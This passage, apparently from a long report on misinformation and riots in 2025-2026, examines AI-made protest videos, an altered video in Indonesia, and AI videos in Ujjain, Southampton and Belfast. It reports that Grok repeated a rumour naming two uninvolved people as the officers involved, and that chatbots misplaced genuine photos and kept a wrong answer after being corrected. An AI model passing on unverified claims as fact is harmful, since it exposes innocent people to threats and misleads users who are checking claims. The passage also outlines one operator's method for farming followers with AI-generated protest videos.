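Videos of invented protests became a common product of the same business. *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI videos of protests in 18 countries. The videos had 89 million views, an average of about 15,000 each, and the most viewed reached four million.

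Someone who ran at least three of the accounts explained the method to Maldita.es. The operator opens several accounts with temporary email addresses and checks which country is in the news. The operator then uses a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora to make videos of marches there, with about 30 free videos per address. A strong trend can bring 50,000 followers in three or four days. Once an account has 10,000 followers, it can qualify for TikTok's payments to creators, worth perhaps $1,000 to $1,500 a month, or the operator can sell it. The cause matters so little that one account posted support for both candidates in Chile's presidential election within hours.

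British protests were a popular subject for AI-made videos in 2026. In July Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found TikTok accounts with videos of invented London protests, at least one of which carried an AI label. Two of the accounts mostly showed AI-generated models making romantic pitches, with protest videos in between. In September Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) quoted experts who thought such videos were meant to "amplify societal polarisation". If the operator who spoke to Maldita.es is typical, polarisation may be a side effect of trying to gain followers.

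Some of the fakes accompanied real protests. Hundreds of people reportedly blocked roads near Portsmouth on 6 September 2026 after about 140 migrants came ashore, and the next day Full Fact's *Fake images of Portsmouth small boats protest circulate online* (2026) identified two AI-generated images of the protest. In November, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined an AI video of a crowd chanting "Deport" in nearby Gosport, where there had also been real protests. Other fakes were not based on real protests. For example, West Midlands Police told Full Fact that they knew of no protest like the one in a video supposedly filmed in Birmingham.

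A fake picture of a protest could help cause a real one by persuading people that many others share their anger and are willing to act on it. They would be like Shibutani's newcomer, who takes a crowd as evidence that something has happened. Some viewers do believe the fakes. An AI picture of protesting "Epping mums", made with Grok, was shared more than 5,400 times from one Facebook post, and some commenters seemed to think the women were real, according to Full Fact's *‘Epping mums’ image is AI creation*. But a picture of a march that has supposedly already happened doesn't tell people where to gather.

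People can also use this kind of video to recruit protesters by adding the date of a protest. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes a network of at least 25 accounts that spread AI-generated material against the government and tried to bring people to protests planned for 25 March 2026. Maldita.es also found calls to protest on particular dates among the commercial videos it examined.

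Producers who follow the news will usually publish after an event, as they did in Portsmouth, so most of their work is more likely to add to unrest than to start it. The hours between a shocking crime and the first riot are an exception, because the crime is then the news they are following, as it was for Europe Invasion after the Southport attack.

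## Indonesia 2025 and Ujjain 2026: was fake video a trigger?

Most of the AI-made videos of British protests appeared after real unrest or were unrelated to any. In Indonesia in August 2025 and in the Indian city of Ujjain in September 2026, false videos reportedly appeared before the unrest. Looters broke into the home of Indonesia's finance minister less than two weeks after she denied saying the words in a viral clip. In Ujjain, police linked AI-made videos about a mosque to a clash in which stones injured six officers.

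### What the finance minister said about teachers

On 7 August 2025 Sri Mulyani Indrawati, then the finance minister, spoke at a science and technology convention in Bandung, partly about spending on teachers and lecturers. A video that seemed to show her calling teachers a burden on the state then went viral. It is unclear when it first appeared, but by 19 August it was so widespread that she responded on Instagram. According to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025), she wrote that she had never said this and that the video was "a hoax, a result of deepfake".

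Her actual remarks were less insulting, but on the same subject. VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* quotes a passage that neither she nor her ministry disputed. She mentioned complaints on social media that teachers and lecturers were undervalued because their salaries were small, and called this a challenge for state finances. She then asked whether the state had to provide all the money or whether the public should contribute. A teacher on a low salary could have been offended by an accurate report of the speech.

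Officials called the video a deepfake, but their descriptions leave some doubt about what AI did. Sri Mulyani said someone had spliced together several clips of her speech, Tempo reported. A ministry spokesman told the state news agency ANTARA that the video was both a deepfake and an edited excerpt. Both could be true, since someone could cut real footage and use AI to generate the missing words. But clips can be spliced with ordinary editing software, and a video made only from her real words would not be synthetic media. The OECD's *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the video a deepfake but relies on news coverage and adds no independent test of it.

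The label may also have helped the ministry, because people who heard that the video was a deepfake could easily conclude that the minister had said nothing objectionable about teachers' pay. This resembles the liar's dividend, except that the video was false.

### From the denial to the looting

Six days after the denial, on 25 August, protesters gathered outside parliament in Jakarta, angry about a housing allowance for members of parliament of 50 million rupiah (about $3,000) a month, nearly ten times the capital's minimum wage. On the evening of 28 August a police armoured vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old delivery driver. Footage of his death spread quickly, and the protests grew, reached many other cities and became much more violent. Looters entered Sri Mulyani's home, on the outskirts of Jakarta, in the early hours of 31 August.

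The altered video therefore appeared at least twelve days before the looting, but the row over the allowance and the driver's death were more recent when the looting began. The protesters' main complaints were about parliament and the police. If any video triggered the worst of the violence, it was probably the genuine footage of the armoured vehicle.

Many people evidently saw the altered video, and some believed it. ANTARA recalled a strong public reaction, with critics accusing the minister of disrespecting the teaching profession. It is unclear how many people watched the video or whether the looters were among them. *ANALISIS SEMIOTIKA ROLAND BARTHES* (Maulia, 2026) studied the version that circulated on X, but it used a method for interpreting signs and symbols, which cannot show who was persuaded. The denial had also had far longer to spread than the police correction in Southport,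 and anyone who still believed the video on 31 August had either missed the denial or rejected it.

### Five looted homes

Crowds looted the homes of at least four other politicians on 30 and 31 August. All four were members of parliament, and each had recently angered people in a different way.

| Politician | What people were angry about | Was it genuine? |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Sahroni | He called people who wanted to dissolve parliament the stupidest in the world | Yes |
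| Nafa Urbach | She defended the housing allowance by describing the traffic on her way to work | Yes |
| Eko Patrio | He danced at a session of parliament, then posted a parody of himself as a DJ when people complained | Yes, but some captions falsely said the dance celebrated a pay rise |
| Uya Kuya | He danced at the same session | Real footage with the same false captions |
| Sri Mulyani | She seemed to call teachers a burden on the state | No, someone had altered the video |

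Looters took Sahroni's and Urbach's belongings after remarks the two had really made, so they did not need a falsehood to choose a target. There was a falsehood in Uya Kuya's case, but it did not require AI. A false caption presented the dance, which took place on 15 August, before the protests, as a celebration of the allowance. Parliament's ethics council later cleared him and described him as a victim of false reports.

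The five people whose homes were looted had all become known for a clip or remark that seemed to show contempt for ordinary people. All 580 members of Indonesia's parliament were entitled to the same allowance, but most of their homes were left intact that week. This suggests that such notoriety helped determine whose homes the crowds chose, and that it mattered little whether the clip was genuine. Looking only at the looted homes could exaggerate the pattern, however, because other politicians may have caused as much offence without being attacked.

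On this reading, the altered video might help explain why looters went to Sri Mulyani's home, but not why Indonesia had riots. Even the choice of her home has other possible explanations. She was responsible for taxes and the budget during a dispute over public money, and earlier in August she had drawn criticism for comparing taxes to Islamic almsgiving, a comparison she really had made. Looters also need an address, which a clip from a speech does not provide.

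It is impossible to say whether her home would have been safe without the video, but the protests would almost certainly have taken place, and crowds would probably still have looted some politicians' homes. AI at most made her appear to speak the invented words. A video is more convincing than a made-up quotation, but the false captions about the dance led to much the same result.

### A mosque in the way of a road

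Ujjain is a Hindu pilgrimage city in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. It is widening its roads for Simhastha 2028, a festival that attracts millions of pilgrims every twelve years. More than 80 religious and commercial structures stand in the way of one 1,250-metre stretch, according to *Dispute over Shahi Masjid in Ujjain* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia. One of them is part of the Shahi Masjid, an old mosque in the city centre.

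Press reports disagreed on how much of the mosque would be removed. *Ujjain Shahi Masjid issue already resolved* (2026), from the news agency IANS, describes a section of about 9 feet by 4, or 36 square feet. *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal* (Batta, 2026) gives 160 square feet, including a minaret and a prayer room. By either figure, the official plan fell far short of demolishing the whole mosque, which some social media posts claimed was happening.

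The clash took place on Monday 28 September 2026. The times below come mainly from The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026) and the police account in Nai Dunia's *Uproar in Ujjain Fueled by Rumors* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | The High Court allows the partial demolition |
| Saturday 26 September | Protests over the mosque are under way |
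| Sunday 27 September | A man on Instagram asks as many people as possible to come to Chhatri Chowk, the square near the mosque |
| Sunday night | People gather at the mosque. Its committee agrees to remove the section itself, and protesters reportedly disperse |
| Monday, about 8 a.m. | News that work has started spreads, and the crowd grows |
| Monday morning, exact time unknown | Another man posts a video saying that police have brought a digger and that everyone should hurry to the mosque |
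| Monday, about 9.30 a.m. | People start throwing stones at the police |
| Time unknown | Two accounts post videos that police describe as AI-made |

Police used tear gas and charged the crowd with batons. About 5 kilometres away, a group of women blocked a road that pilgrims use to reach the temples. Mehta (2026) reported in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* that six police officers were injured and received first aid.

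### What the police said about AI

In *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes*, an article on a film and politics website, Kumar (2026) blamed "the entire clash" on a fake AI-generated video. According to Kumar, fake images of the whole mosque being demolished brought the crowd to the site.

Jagran's *AI Pictures and Videos Spoil the Mood in Ujjain* (2026) reports that police found AI-made pictures and videos among the misleading material, along with posts falsely claiming that the authorities were pulling down the entire mosque. Other posts compared the work to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992, setting off riots across India. Others told people to go to the mosque and stop the work.

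Police accused four young men who called themselves influencers of spreading this material. In the details police gave Nai Dunia, they mentioned AI only in connection with videos on two of the accounts. They also described three calls to gather: the message about Chhatri Chowk, the video about the digger, and one asking people to come to the mosque at two in the morning. Apparently, a person with a phone could have made any of these without AI. As in Southport, the messages most closely connected with the crowd were the ones that gave people a place to go.

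The video about the digger may have been partly true. Nai Dunia reported that diggers stood ready on Sunday night, although The New Indian Express reported that the administration had withdrawn them after the agreement. On Monday morning the committee's own workers were using hammers. Someone who saw a digger and heard hammering could have honestly believed that the authorities were demolishing the mosque, so police may find it hard to separate misinformation from disinformation.

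Nobody outside the police appears to have confirmed that AI made any of the videos. Police say that people moved towards the mosque and pushed through the barricades after the digger message and other false posts had circulated, which would put at least some of the fakes before the stone-throwing, though people had already been protesting for two days by then. Police have not said when the two accounts' AI-made videos appeared. There is fairly good evidence that false or alarming posts came before the violence, but only weak evidence that AI videos did.

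The police also had reasons to emphasise online agitators. They had put about 2,500 officers around the mosque and still lost control of the crowd. Nai Dunia asked in its headline whether this was an intelligence failure or planned provocation. The district police chief said young men had come from outside Ujjain to cause trouble. Merseyside Police had also blamed outsiders after Southport, though most of the English rioters were local.

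### The arrests

On the evening of the clash, Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026) reported that police had opened a case against seven people, including social media creators, and detained 15. Mehta put the number of accused that day at ten, five of them influencers. Nai Dunia's *Over 100 Social Media Accounts Blocked* (2026) reported that by 1 October police had registered eight cases against 34 people, arrested 24, and had more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked. They were still trying to find out who had made the inflammatory material.

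These numbers do not show how many people in the crowd saw a fake video. Most of the accused faced allegations such as throwing stones, obstructing officials and inciting the crowd. But police were searching arrested people's phones for contacts and social media activity from before the clash. The findings, if published, could show which posts the accused had opened before they went out, and when, which would be much better evidence than the count of blocked accounts.

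The trials may not settle whether AI was involved. The charges over the posts are for promoting enmity between groups, insulting religious beliefs and spreading false or alarming reports. All of these also apply to a video made without AI, so prosecutors could win without proving how the video was made.

### Would people have come anyway?

Many people in Ujjain objected to the authorities' actual plan, which was to demolish part of the mosque. Protesters had opposed it since Saturday. Mehta reported that later on Monday, after officials had explained the agreement, Muslim women gathered at the mosque in large numbers and demanded that the work stop. They could object to losing part of the building without believing that all of it was coming down.

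In June 2025, a video showed people throwing slippers at the same mosque during a Hindu procession, according to Free Press Journal's *Slippers Thrown At Ujjain Masjid During Jagannath Rath Yatra* (2025). The video went viral, and a large crowd gathered outside a police station that night. There was no suggestion that AI was involved.

The overnight agreement is the best argument that the false posts mattered. If protesters did go home, something brought people back within hours, and a claim that police were breaking the agreement and razing the mosque could have done so. But the sound of hammers and the news that work had begun could also have brought them back, especially those who had never accepted the agreement. The state president of AIMIM, a political party, for example, alleged that some people had bargained away the mosque to protect their businesses.

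This also limited what a denial could achieve. The city's qazi, a senior Muslim cleric, issued a video on Monday morning confirming the agreement and asking people to stay at home and ignore rumours. Local Muslims should have found him more credible than the police. But if Spiro and Starbird are right that denials depend on trust, his support for the agreement would have made him less persuasive to its opponents. It is unclear whether his video came out before the first stones were thrown.

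A few days later, part of the mosque's 120-foot minaret fell during the removal work and damaged the building. The district's chief administrator called it an accident and asked people to ignore false propaganda, according to Batta. Police were guarding the area heavily, and it was reportedly peaceful. People who had believed on Monday that the authorities meant to destroy the mosque may have taken the damage as proof.

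A protest would probably have taken place in Ujjain on 28 September without the false posts, though it might have been smaller and calmer. If the videos were made with AI, they could have seemed to prove that the whole mosque was being demolished, which old footage of another building could not easily have done. But diggers had arrived in the city and many people there remembered Ayodhya, so a few words about a digger may have been convincing enough.

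### The WhatsApp killings of 2018

India had already seen much deadlier violence after rumours spread without generative AI. In 2018 mobs in several states killed more than 20 people after false WhatsApp messages warned that gangs were kidnapping children. On 1 July, villagers in Rainpada, in the western state of Maharashtra, beat five men to death. One widely shared video showed two men on a motorcycle snatching a child from the street. It came from a child-safety film made in Karachi, Pakistan, and someone had cut the ending, in which the men return the child and hold up a sign explaining the message. This took only basic editing, and until WhatsApp limited forwarding, people could send the video to many groups at once. The connection between rumour and violence is clearer than in Indonesia or Ujjain. The mobs accused their victims of the crime described in the messages, and many of the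 victims were strangers passing through. The attackers had no earlier quarrel with them and would have had little reason to attack them without the rumour. Although a street scene from another country was enough to convince the 2018 mobs, a video generator could now set the same kidnapping in the viewer's own village, which might convince more people.

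## Southampton, 2026: a chatbot names the wrong police officers

In Indonesia and Ujjain, officials blamed AI for faking videos that made people angry. The video in Southampton, a port city in southern England, was real. It showed police handcuffing a student as he lay dying, and a riot broke out the evening after its release. Social media users wrongly named two people who had not been there as the officers, and Grok gave the same names to users who asked.

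### The murder and the footage

Late on 3 December 2025, Vickrum Digwa, 23, stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student walking home from a night out. Digwa then lied to the police, saying Nowak had racially abused him. The officers treated Nowak as the suspect and handcuffed him, although he repeatedly told them that he had been stabbed and could not breathe. One officer answered, "I don't think you have, mate." They then read him his rights as he became unresponsive, according to Michigan Public's *In Britain, video of a dying teen handcuffed by police sparks outrage* (2026). Nowak died at the scene.

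On Monday 1 June 2026 a judge sentenced Digwa to life in prison, with a minimum of 21 years. That night the local police force, Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary, released a few minutes of footage from an officer's body camera. Farage called the arrest an example of "anti-white prejudice" and urged the public to respond with "pure, cold rage". Nowak's father had asked people not to use his son's death to create hatred or division.

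The anger had a basis in fact. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced on 1 July that two officers were under investigation for potential gross misconduct. It cited their possible failure to recognise that Nowak needed urgent medical attention and their decision to handcuff him instead of giving first aid. It was also examining whether anyone's race or religion had influenced the officers. The protesters' main accusation, that police had treated Nowak worse because he was white, had therefore been neither proved nor disproved. The investigations were continuing in November, when Nowak's family accused the force of giving them changing accounts of his death, according to Eastern Eye's *Henry Nowak's Family Reveal Why They Lost Trust in the Police* (2026).

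### Two wrong names

The footage opened an information gap about who the officers were, because the force did not name them. People already knew who the killer was, unlike after the Southport attack. Within hours, social media users had wrongly identified the officers as two people in an old photograph. One was Christi Hill, who had left the force in April 2024, some 20 months before the murder. Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online* found that the picture appeared to come from articles about the pair's nomination for a police bravery award. It was a genuine photograph with a false caption, which anyone could have posted without AI. It is unclear who first connected it with the footage, or why.

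| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 4 p.m. | The sentencing ends |
| Monday night | Police release the footage |
| Tuesday 2 June, about 3 a.m. | Hill starts receiving notifications about posts that name her |
| Tuesday, hour unknown | Grok names Hill and her former colleague |
| Tuesday, 1.40 p.m. | The home secretary begins a statement to Parliament that mentions a wrongly identified officer |
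| Tuesday evening | A protest in Southampton turns violent |
| Wednesday 3 June | Hill publishes a denial on LinkedIn |
| Thursday 4 June | Grok's replies now describe the identification as a mistake |

Hill gave two slightly different accounts of that night. She told the BBC that it was "an onslaught from the beginning" (Devlin, Nguyen and Rhoden-Paul, *Woman falsely identified as officer in Nowak case 'scared for safety'*). In Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, she described one or two unpleasant comments, followed four to five hours later by thousands of people. By either account, the names were spreading widely on Tuesday morning, well before the violence. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, provides separate evidence for Hill's former colleague, who was still a police officer. By early Tuesday afternoon, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was telling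 MPs about an officer unrelated to the case who had received death threats and had moved to protect his family.

Devlin and colleagues saw posts from Tuesday in which Grok named Hill and her former colleague, but they did not give the hour, so Grok may have named them before or after the riot began. The rumour almost certainly started with people. V2 Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* (2026) reports that one of Grok's replies attributed the names to "public reports and identifications", which suggests that it was repeating what others had already posted.

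Elon Musk, who owns X, also endorsed the accusation. In *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to ‘create havoc’*, Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel report that he asked about the wrongly named man, "When is this scumbag going to prison?" Musk had 240 million followers, but the date of his post is unclear, and it may have come after the riot.

*Police officers in hiding and false images* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) found that the names also spread beyond X to Facebook and Instagram, and in several languages. Some of the false posts had more than a million views. People also linked Hill to a picture of an officer's hand with claw-like nails, supposedly taken from the body-camera footage. Comparison with the real footage showed that someone had altered the picture, but not whether they had used AI. Robert Jenrick, a Reform UK member of Parliament, was among those who shared it.

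Some users called for extreme violence against the officers, and others wanted to find Hill's family. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, said people had widely published personal details, including home addresses, according to Metro's *‘I was called a murderer and predator over Henry Nowak’s death* (2026). Police moved Hill to a safe house, and her former colleague also went into hiding.

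### What the police left unsaid

Hampshire police criticised people for "sharing names that are simply not true", but did not say which names they meant. The force added that "a police officer" unrelated to the case had received death threats. Hill was no longer a police officer, so a reader could easily think this meant somebody else. The Hampshire branch of the Police Federation eventually confirmed to Full Fact that neither of the two had been involved. On 5 June Metro reported that the force had still not announced this, and Hill agreed that it had "missed the boat".

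A police force may have a good reason not to rule out names one by one. If only a few officers could have been at a scene, each denial makes it easier to work out who was there. This reason was much weaker in Hill's case because she was a former employee, so denying that she had attended would have revealed almost nothing about who did. The force could have asked for her permission to publish the date she left, which former colleagues and employers could have confirmed.

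People had little trust in the police because the force itself was now accused. In Spiro and Starbird's account of the pitted windscreens, residents believed the scientists and authorities who issued the denials, but in Southampton the people angriest about the footage had reason to think the police would protect their own officers. Some of them may have considered a chatbot more independent than the force. If so, Grok was well placed to stop the rumour and did more damage by repeating it.

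### Did the names contribute to the riot?

The protest took place outside Southampton's central police station. *A Tragedy Exploited* (2026), by Hope not Hate, a British group that monitors the far right, reports that the Southampton Patriots did most of the organising, while Turning Point UK and Patriots of Britain publicised the protest. Tommy Robinson was among the speakers. The crowd included local people, anti-migrant groups from the surrounding area and far-right activists from other parts of the country, and chanted Nowak's words, "I can't breathe".

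After the speeches, many of the best-known activists left. An angry crowd walked towards the area where Nowak had died and met a line of police. Some protesters knelt peacefully. Others threw bricks, bottles and office chairs, and one group set a large bin alight and pushed it at the officers. The chief constable, Alexis Boon, said some people had "clearly arrived intending to cause disorder", according to Adnkronos' *Violent protests in Southampton over Nowak case, 11 officers injured* (2026). That article reported 11 injured officers, and a later count in *Three more men jailed for Henry Nowak protest violence* was 12.

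The false names came before this violence, but little evidence connects the two. Hope not Hate describes speeches about race, diversity policies and "two-tier policing", and does not mention the names. The crowd also went to a police station and then towards the murder scene, both of which fitted the true story, whereas the Southport rioters went to a mosque, which fitted the false description of the attacker. People acting on the false identification might have gone to the home of one of the accused. The published addresses made that possible, and the police may have prevented it when they moved the accused.

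Courts quickly jailed 13 men for terms ranging from two years to three years and three months. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Thirteen men sentenced following violent disorder in Southampton* (2026) describes what most of the men threw or did, but not what any of them had read beforehand. The home towns it gives are all in Hampshire. As in 2024, well-known activists may have travelled to the protest while mostly local people fought the police. The list may exaggerate the share of local people, since local officers can probably identify local men sooner than strangers.

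The riot would very probably have happened without the false names. The footage alone gave people a reason to gather outside a police station, and viewers could be furious with the officers without knowing their names. In this respect it resembles the genuine footage of the armoured vehicle in Jakarta. The false names harmed the two people wrongly identified, and that harm would have been serious even if nobody had rioted.

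### How Grok came to repeat a rumour

X users can tag Grok under a post to ask it a question, often something like "is this real?". According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, it usually replies publicly in fewer than 450 characters. This makes it convenient for checking a rumour, and Hill was alarmed that people were using it as a "fact-checking tool".

A language model is trained on text collected before a certain date, so a chatbot answers questions about newer events by searching for recent material and writing a reply based on what it finds. In the first hours after the footage came out, there was no official list of names, but there were many posts naming Hill. The old articles about the bravery award would have made the false part of the claim more plausible, because they correctly showed that she had served in Hampshire.

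Repetition is poor evidence when people are copying one another, but a chatbot can easily treat it as good evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are trying to identify one of a force's 3,000 officers from a video, and that a person who posts a name is 50 times as likely to pick the right officer as any particular wrong one. Before anyone posts, each officer has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the one in the video. One post naming an officer raises that officer's chance to about 1.6 per cent. If a second person independently arrives at the same name, the chance rises to 45 per cent, and a third raises it to 98 per cent. But if everyone after the first person copied the name, the chance stays at 1.6 per cent, even after 10,000 copies.

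Grok generates a reply that fits its instructions and the text it has retrieved, rather than working through a calculation like this. When that text repeats one name many times, the name becomes a likely reply. To discount the copies, Grok would have to trace the posts to their source, which even experienced investigators have struggled to do for the false name at Southport.

Grok may also have tried to match faces. Devlin and colleagues report that its posts on Thursday described the error as a "mistake in visual identification". A general-purpose chatbot can usually describe a uniform or a hairstyle, but many officers share those, and it is hard to recognise anyone from a frame of body-camera footage taken at night. Grok's explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a chatbot generates an apology in the same way as any other answer and may not have access to a record of how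 it produced the earlier one. The original reply referred to "public reports", which suggests that Grok copied other posts. Both could have contributed, and only X or xAI, the company that makes Grok, could check.

Grok could have given a better answer by saying that the police had not named the officers, which was true and easily fits into 450 characters. But developers train chatbots to be helpful, and a user who asks for a name may regard a reply without one as a failure. A rule against naming private individuals without an official source would have prevented the error, but it would also block some correct answers.

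Grok's reply became another public post with the wrong names in it. People could quote it as proof, and those quotations added to the material that the next search might find. Hill said Grok would "confirm" that she was the arresting officer and that this was "fuelling the fire". It is unclear how many people saw Grok's replies or changed their minds because of them. The broadcaster 7 News had started a similar loop after the Bondi Junction attack, but a chatbot, unlike a broadcaster, can repeat its mistake separately to each person who asks.

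People who ask whether a claim is true have some doubt about it and might decide not to share it. During the 2011 riots, Twitter users who doubted the rumour about Birmingham Children's Hospital got answers from people with local knowledge. In Southampton, some people who had doubts asked Grok, and it repeated the rumour in its answer. This was the clearest effect of AI in an otherwise ordinary case of mistaken identity.

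### Los Angeles and Minneapolis

Chatbots had made similar errors before. After the Bondi Beach attack in December 2025, Grok amplified false claims about the identity of a bystander who disarmed one of the gunmen, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025).

During the protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, chatbots gave wrong locations for photographs, both real ones from the city and one falsely linked to it. Dodds, in *Fake videos and AI chatbots drive disinformation about LA protests*, describes real pictures of National Guard troops sleeping on a crowded floor in Los Angeles. Grok and ChatGPT both wrongly told users that these probably came from Afghanistan in 2021. People were also sharing a photograph of a pallet of bricks as proof that outsiders had funded the protests. The photograph showed a street in New Jersey, but a chatbot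 said it was "likely" from Los Angeles and did not change its answer when a user corrected it.

The error about the troops had an effect like the liar's dividend, although nobody had to lie. Anyone who wanted to dismiss genuine evidence could cite two chatbots. Their agreement may have made the answer more convincing, but it was weak evidence if both had relied on the same misleading material or made the same kind of guess.

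These cases show that the Southampton mistake was not isolated, but they do not show how often chatbots are wrong about breaking news. Journalists report striking errors and have little reason to count the times a chatbot correctly rejected a rumour. To measure the error rate fairly, researchers would ask several chatbots the same questions every hour after an event, then score the answers once the facts were known.

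In Minneapolis, people used AI to invent evidence of a federal agent's identity. After the masked agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, a protester, in January 2026, dozens of posts carried AI-generated images presented as "unmasking" him, according to *'Misrepresent reality'* (Goldhamer and Chopra, 2026). An image generator cannot recover a face that the camera never recorded. It fills in the covered part with plausible features, and different attempts can produce different faces.

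Later that month, federal agents in the same city killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame from the grainy footage. The resulting image showed an agent without a head, yet it spread across four platforms, and Senator Dick Durbin displayed it in the US Senate. Some users thought Pretti was holding a weapon, but the original footage showed a phone.

Hill could at least point out that the photograph was old and that she had left the force. Someone who resembles an AI-generated face has no original photograph to refer to, and may have to prove where they were that night.

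## Belfast 2026 and Liverpool 2025: two tests of what false claims add

A week after the Southampton riot, a worse one broke out in Belfast. The footage behind it was again real, and people who guessed that the suspect was a migrant were right. In Liverpool a year earlier, false claims about a driver who hit a crowd drew tens of millions of views, but no riot followed. The two cases help test whether a riot requires a false claim about who committed a crime, and whether the police can prevent a riot by quickly publishing the truth.

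### The Belfast stabbing and the call for men

At about 10.30 p.m. on Monday 8 June 2026, a man with a knife attacked Stephen Ogilvie, who was in his forties, on a street in north Belfast. Ogilvie lost his left eye. Bystanders fought the attacker off, one of them with a hurling stick, and police arrested a Sudanese refugee at the scene. They later charged him with attempted murder. An onlooker filmed the attack, and Tommy Robinson posted a 54-second clip on X overnight, according to The New Region's *Belfast violence fuelled by anti-migrant accounts online* (2026).

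The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) timestamped each statement in its *Stakeholder update* (2026). Most of the other times below come from Hope not Hate's *The Belfast Riots* (2026) and The Journal's *'Civil war is coming'*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June, early hours | Local far-right networks share a list of places where men should gather at 7 p.m. |
| Before 9 a.m. | Facebook groups post the list as a graphic |
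| 9.50 a.m. | Police say they believe the suspect is Somali |
| 12.36 p.m. | Police correct this to Sudanese |
| Just after 2 p.m. | Robinson posts a list of protest locations on X |
| 3 p.m. | Police say they know of calls for protests, and appeal for calm |
| From 6 p.m. | People gather in Belfast |
| Shortly after 8.15 p.m. | Rioters set a bus on fire |
| 8.40 p.m. | Police report disorder in several parts of Northern Ireland |

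The call to gather came hours before the police said anything about the suspect's nationality, so whoever wrote it had presumably guessed from the video that he was a migrant. The message also called for violence more openly than anything known from Southport. The WhatsApp version listed 26 locations in and around Belfast and told men to wear dark clothing and "be prepared to fight or be arrested", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Racist riots in Belfast recall the darkest days of the Troubles* (2026). In Carrickfergus, near Belfast, a group called the Official Protestant Coalition advised people to cover their faces and leave their phones at home.

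English and Scottish activists then took the list to X, where it grew to 70 locations across the United Kingdom. Robinson's post had more than 8.4 million views, and Elon Musk's repost of it 6.9 million. By then the list had been on local Facebook pages for at least five hours, so Robinson and Musk did not start the call, though their posts may have brought more people out.

### One night in a dozen towns

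On Tuesday night masked men burned cars and buses in Belfast, then moved into residential streets, where they kicked in doors and looked for immigrants. The fire service attended 62 incidents between 7 p.m. and midnight. The government said that 27 people had lost their homes, the youngest a two-month-old baby. One family who fled was from Africa and had lived in Belfast for more than 20 years. By 16 June, 42 officers had been injured and police had made 35 arrests, according to 4ni's *PSNI Rejects Criticism of Public Disorder Response* (2026).

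The police also listed disorder that night in Portadown, Armagh, Bangor, Lisburn, Enniskillen and several other towns. People in England had several days to copy the Southport riot in 2024, but police in Northern Ireland were reporting trouble in several places less than half an hour after the first bus burned. That left little time for imitation, so the lists of places and times are a better explanation for the spread. Hope not Hate also reports incidents outside Northern Ireland, with about 300 masked men on the streets of Glasgow, racist abuse of delivery drivers in Liverpool and an arson attack on an imam's home in Bolton.

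On Wednesday morning an anonymous message told all Belfast businesses to close at 11 a.m. Shops, cafes and pubs closed, about a dozen schools sent children home, and public transport stopped at 5.30 p.m. That evening rioters attacked a hotel for asylum seekers in Glengormley, on the edge of the city, and threw petrol bombs at police, but there was no disorder at most of the 26 locations on the WhatsApp list. A list of places and times does not guarantee a crowd, even the night after a riot. The message to businesses still disrupted the city, because people had seen what happened on Tuesday and could not safely assume that it was a bluff.

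### The falsehoods that did circulate

Plenty of false material accompanied the riots.

| Claim or image | What was wrong with it | When it circulated |
|---|---|---|
| The victim was a boy of 15 | He was in his forties | Soon after the attack |
| The victim had died, or the attacker had beheaded him | He was alive in hospital | At least partly before the riot |
| The suspect was Somali | A police error | Tuesday morning |
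| A photograph of the victim in hospital | It showed somebody else | By Wednesday afternoon |
| A burning house in Belfast | It was in Ballymena in 2025 | Tuesday, during the riot |
| People throwing objects at police vehicles | The attack took place on 4 May | After the riot began |
| A huge fire, with a crowd chanting "send them home" | A pipeline explosion in Dagestan, Russia, with added sound | After the riot began |
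| A man with a hurley hitting African migrants in a boat | AI made it | By Wednesday |

The three videos cannot have started the riot, because they claimed to show one already under way. Full Fact's *Footage of 2025 Ballymena fire falsely linked to recent Belfast riots* (2026) found that the house in one video had burned a year earlier, and Full Fact's *Video of projectiles hurled at PSNI vehicles predates recent violent scenes* (2026) traced the footage of police vehicles to trouble after a car meet-up. Such a video might have led someone in another town to go out, but genuine footage of burning houses was also available that evening. The Dagestan video spread on Telegram, according to *Weekly Pulse June 18* (2026), a newsletter from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers. Anyone with basic editing software could have added the chanting.

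The false claims about the victim are more likely to have contributed. They spread early enough, since the police were already correcting "inaccurate online posts" about his condition at 12.36 p.m. on Tuesday, and people might well be angrier about a dead child than about a wounded man. An Irish county councillor shared the claim that the victim had died. But men were receiving instructions to come and fight while most people were still asleep, and the real video showed a man kneeling over another with a knife. The rumours may have enlarged the crowd, but it is hard to believe that no crowd would have gathered without them.

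The police published the only false claim in the table about the suspect's identity. It stood for less than three hours and set off a wave of abuse against Somalis. Rupert Lowe, a member of Parliament who leads the Restore Britain party, said his party would deport all Somalis. After the correction, many far-right accounts replied that the man's country made no difference because he was not white, so the police's error was not the reason for their anger.

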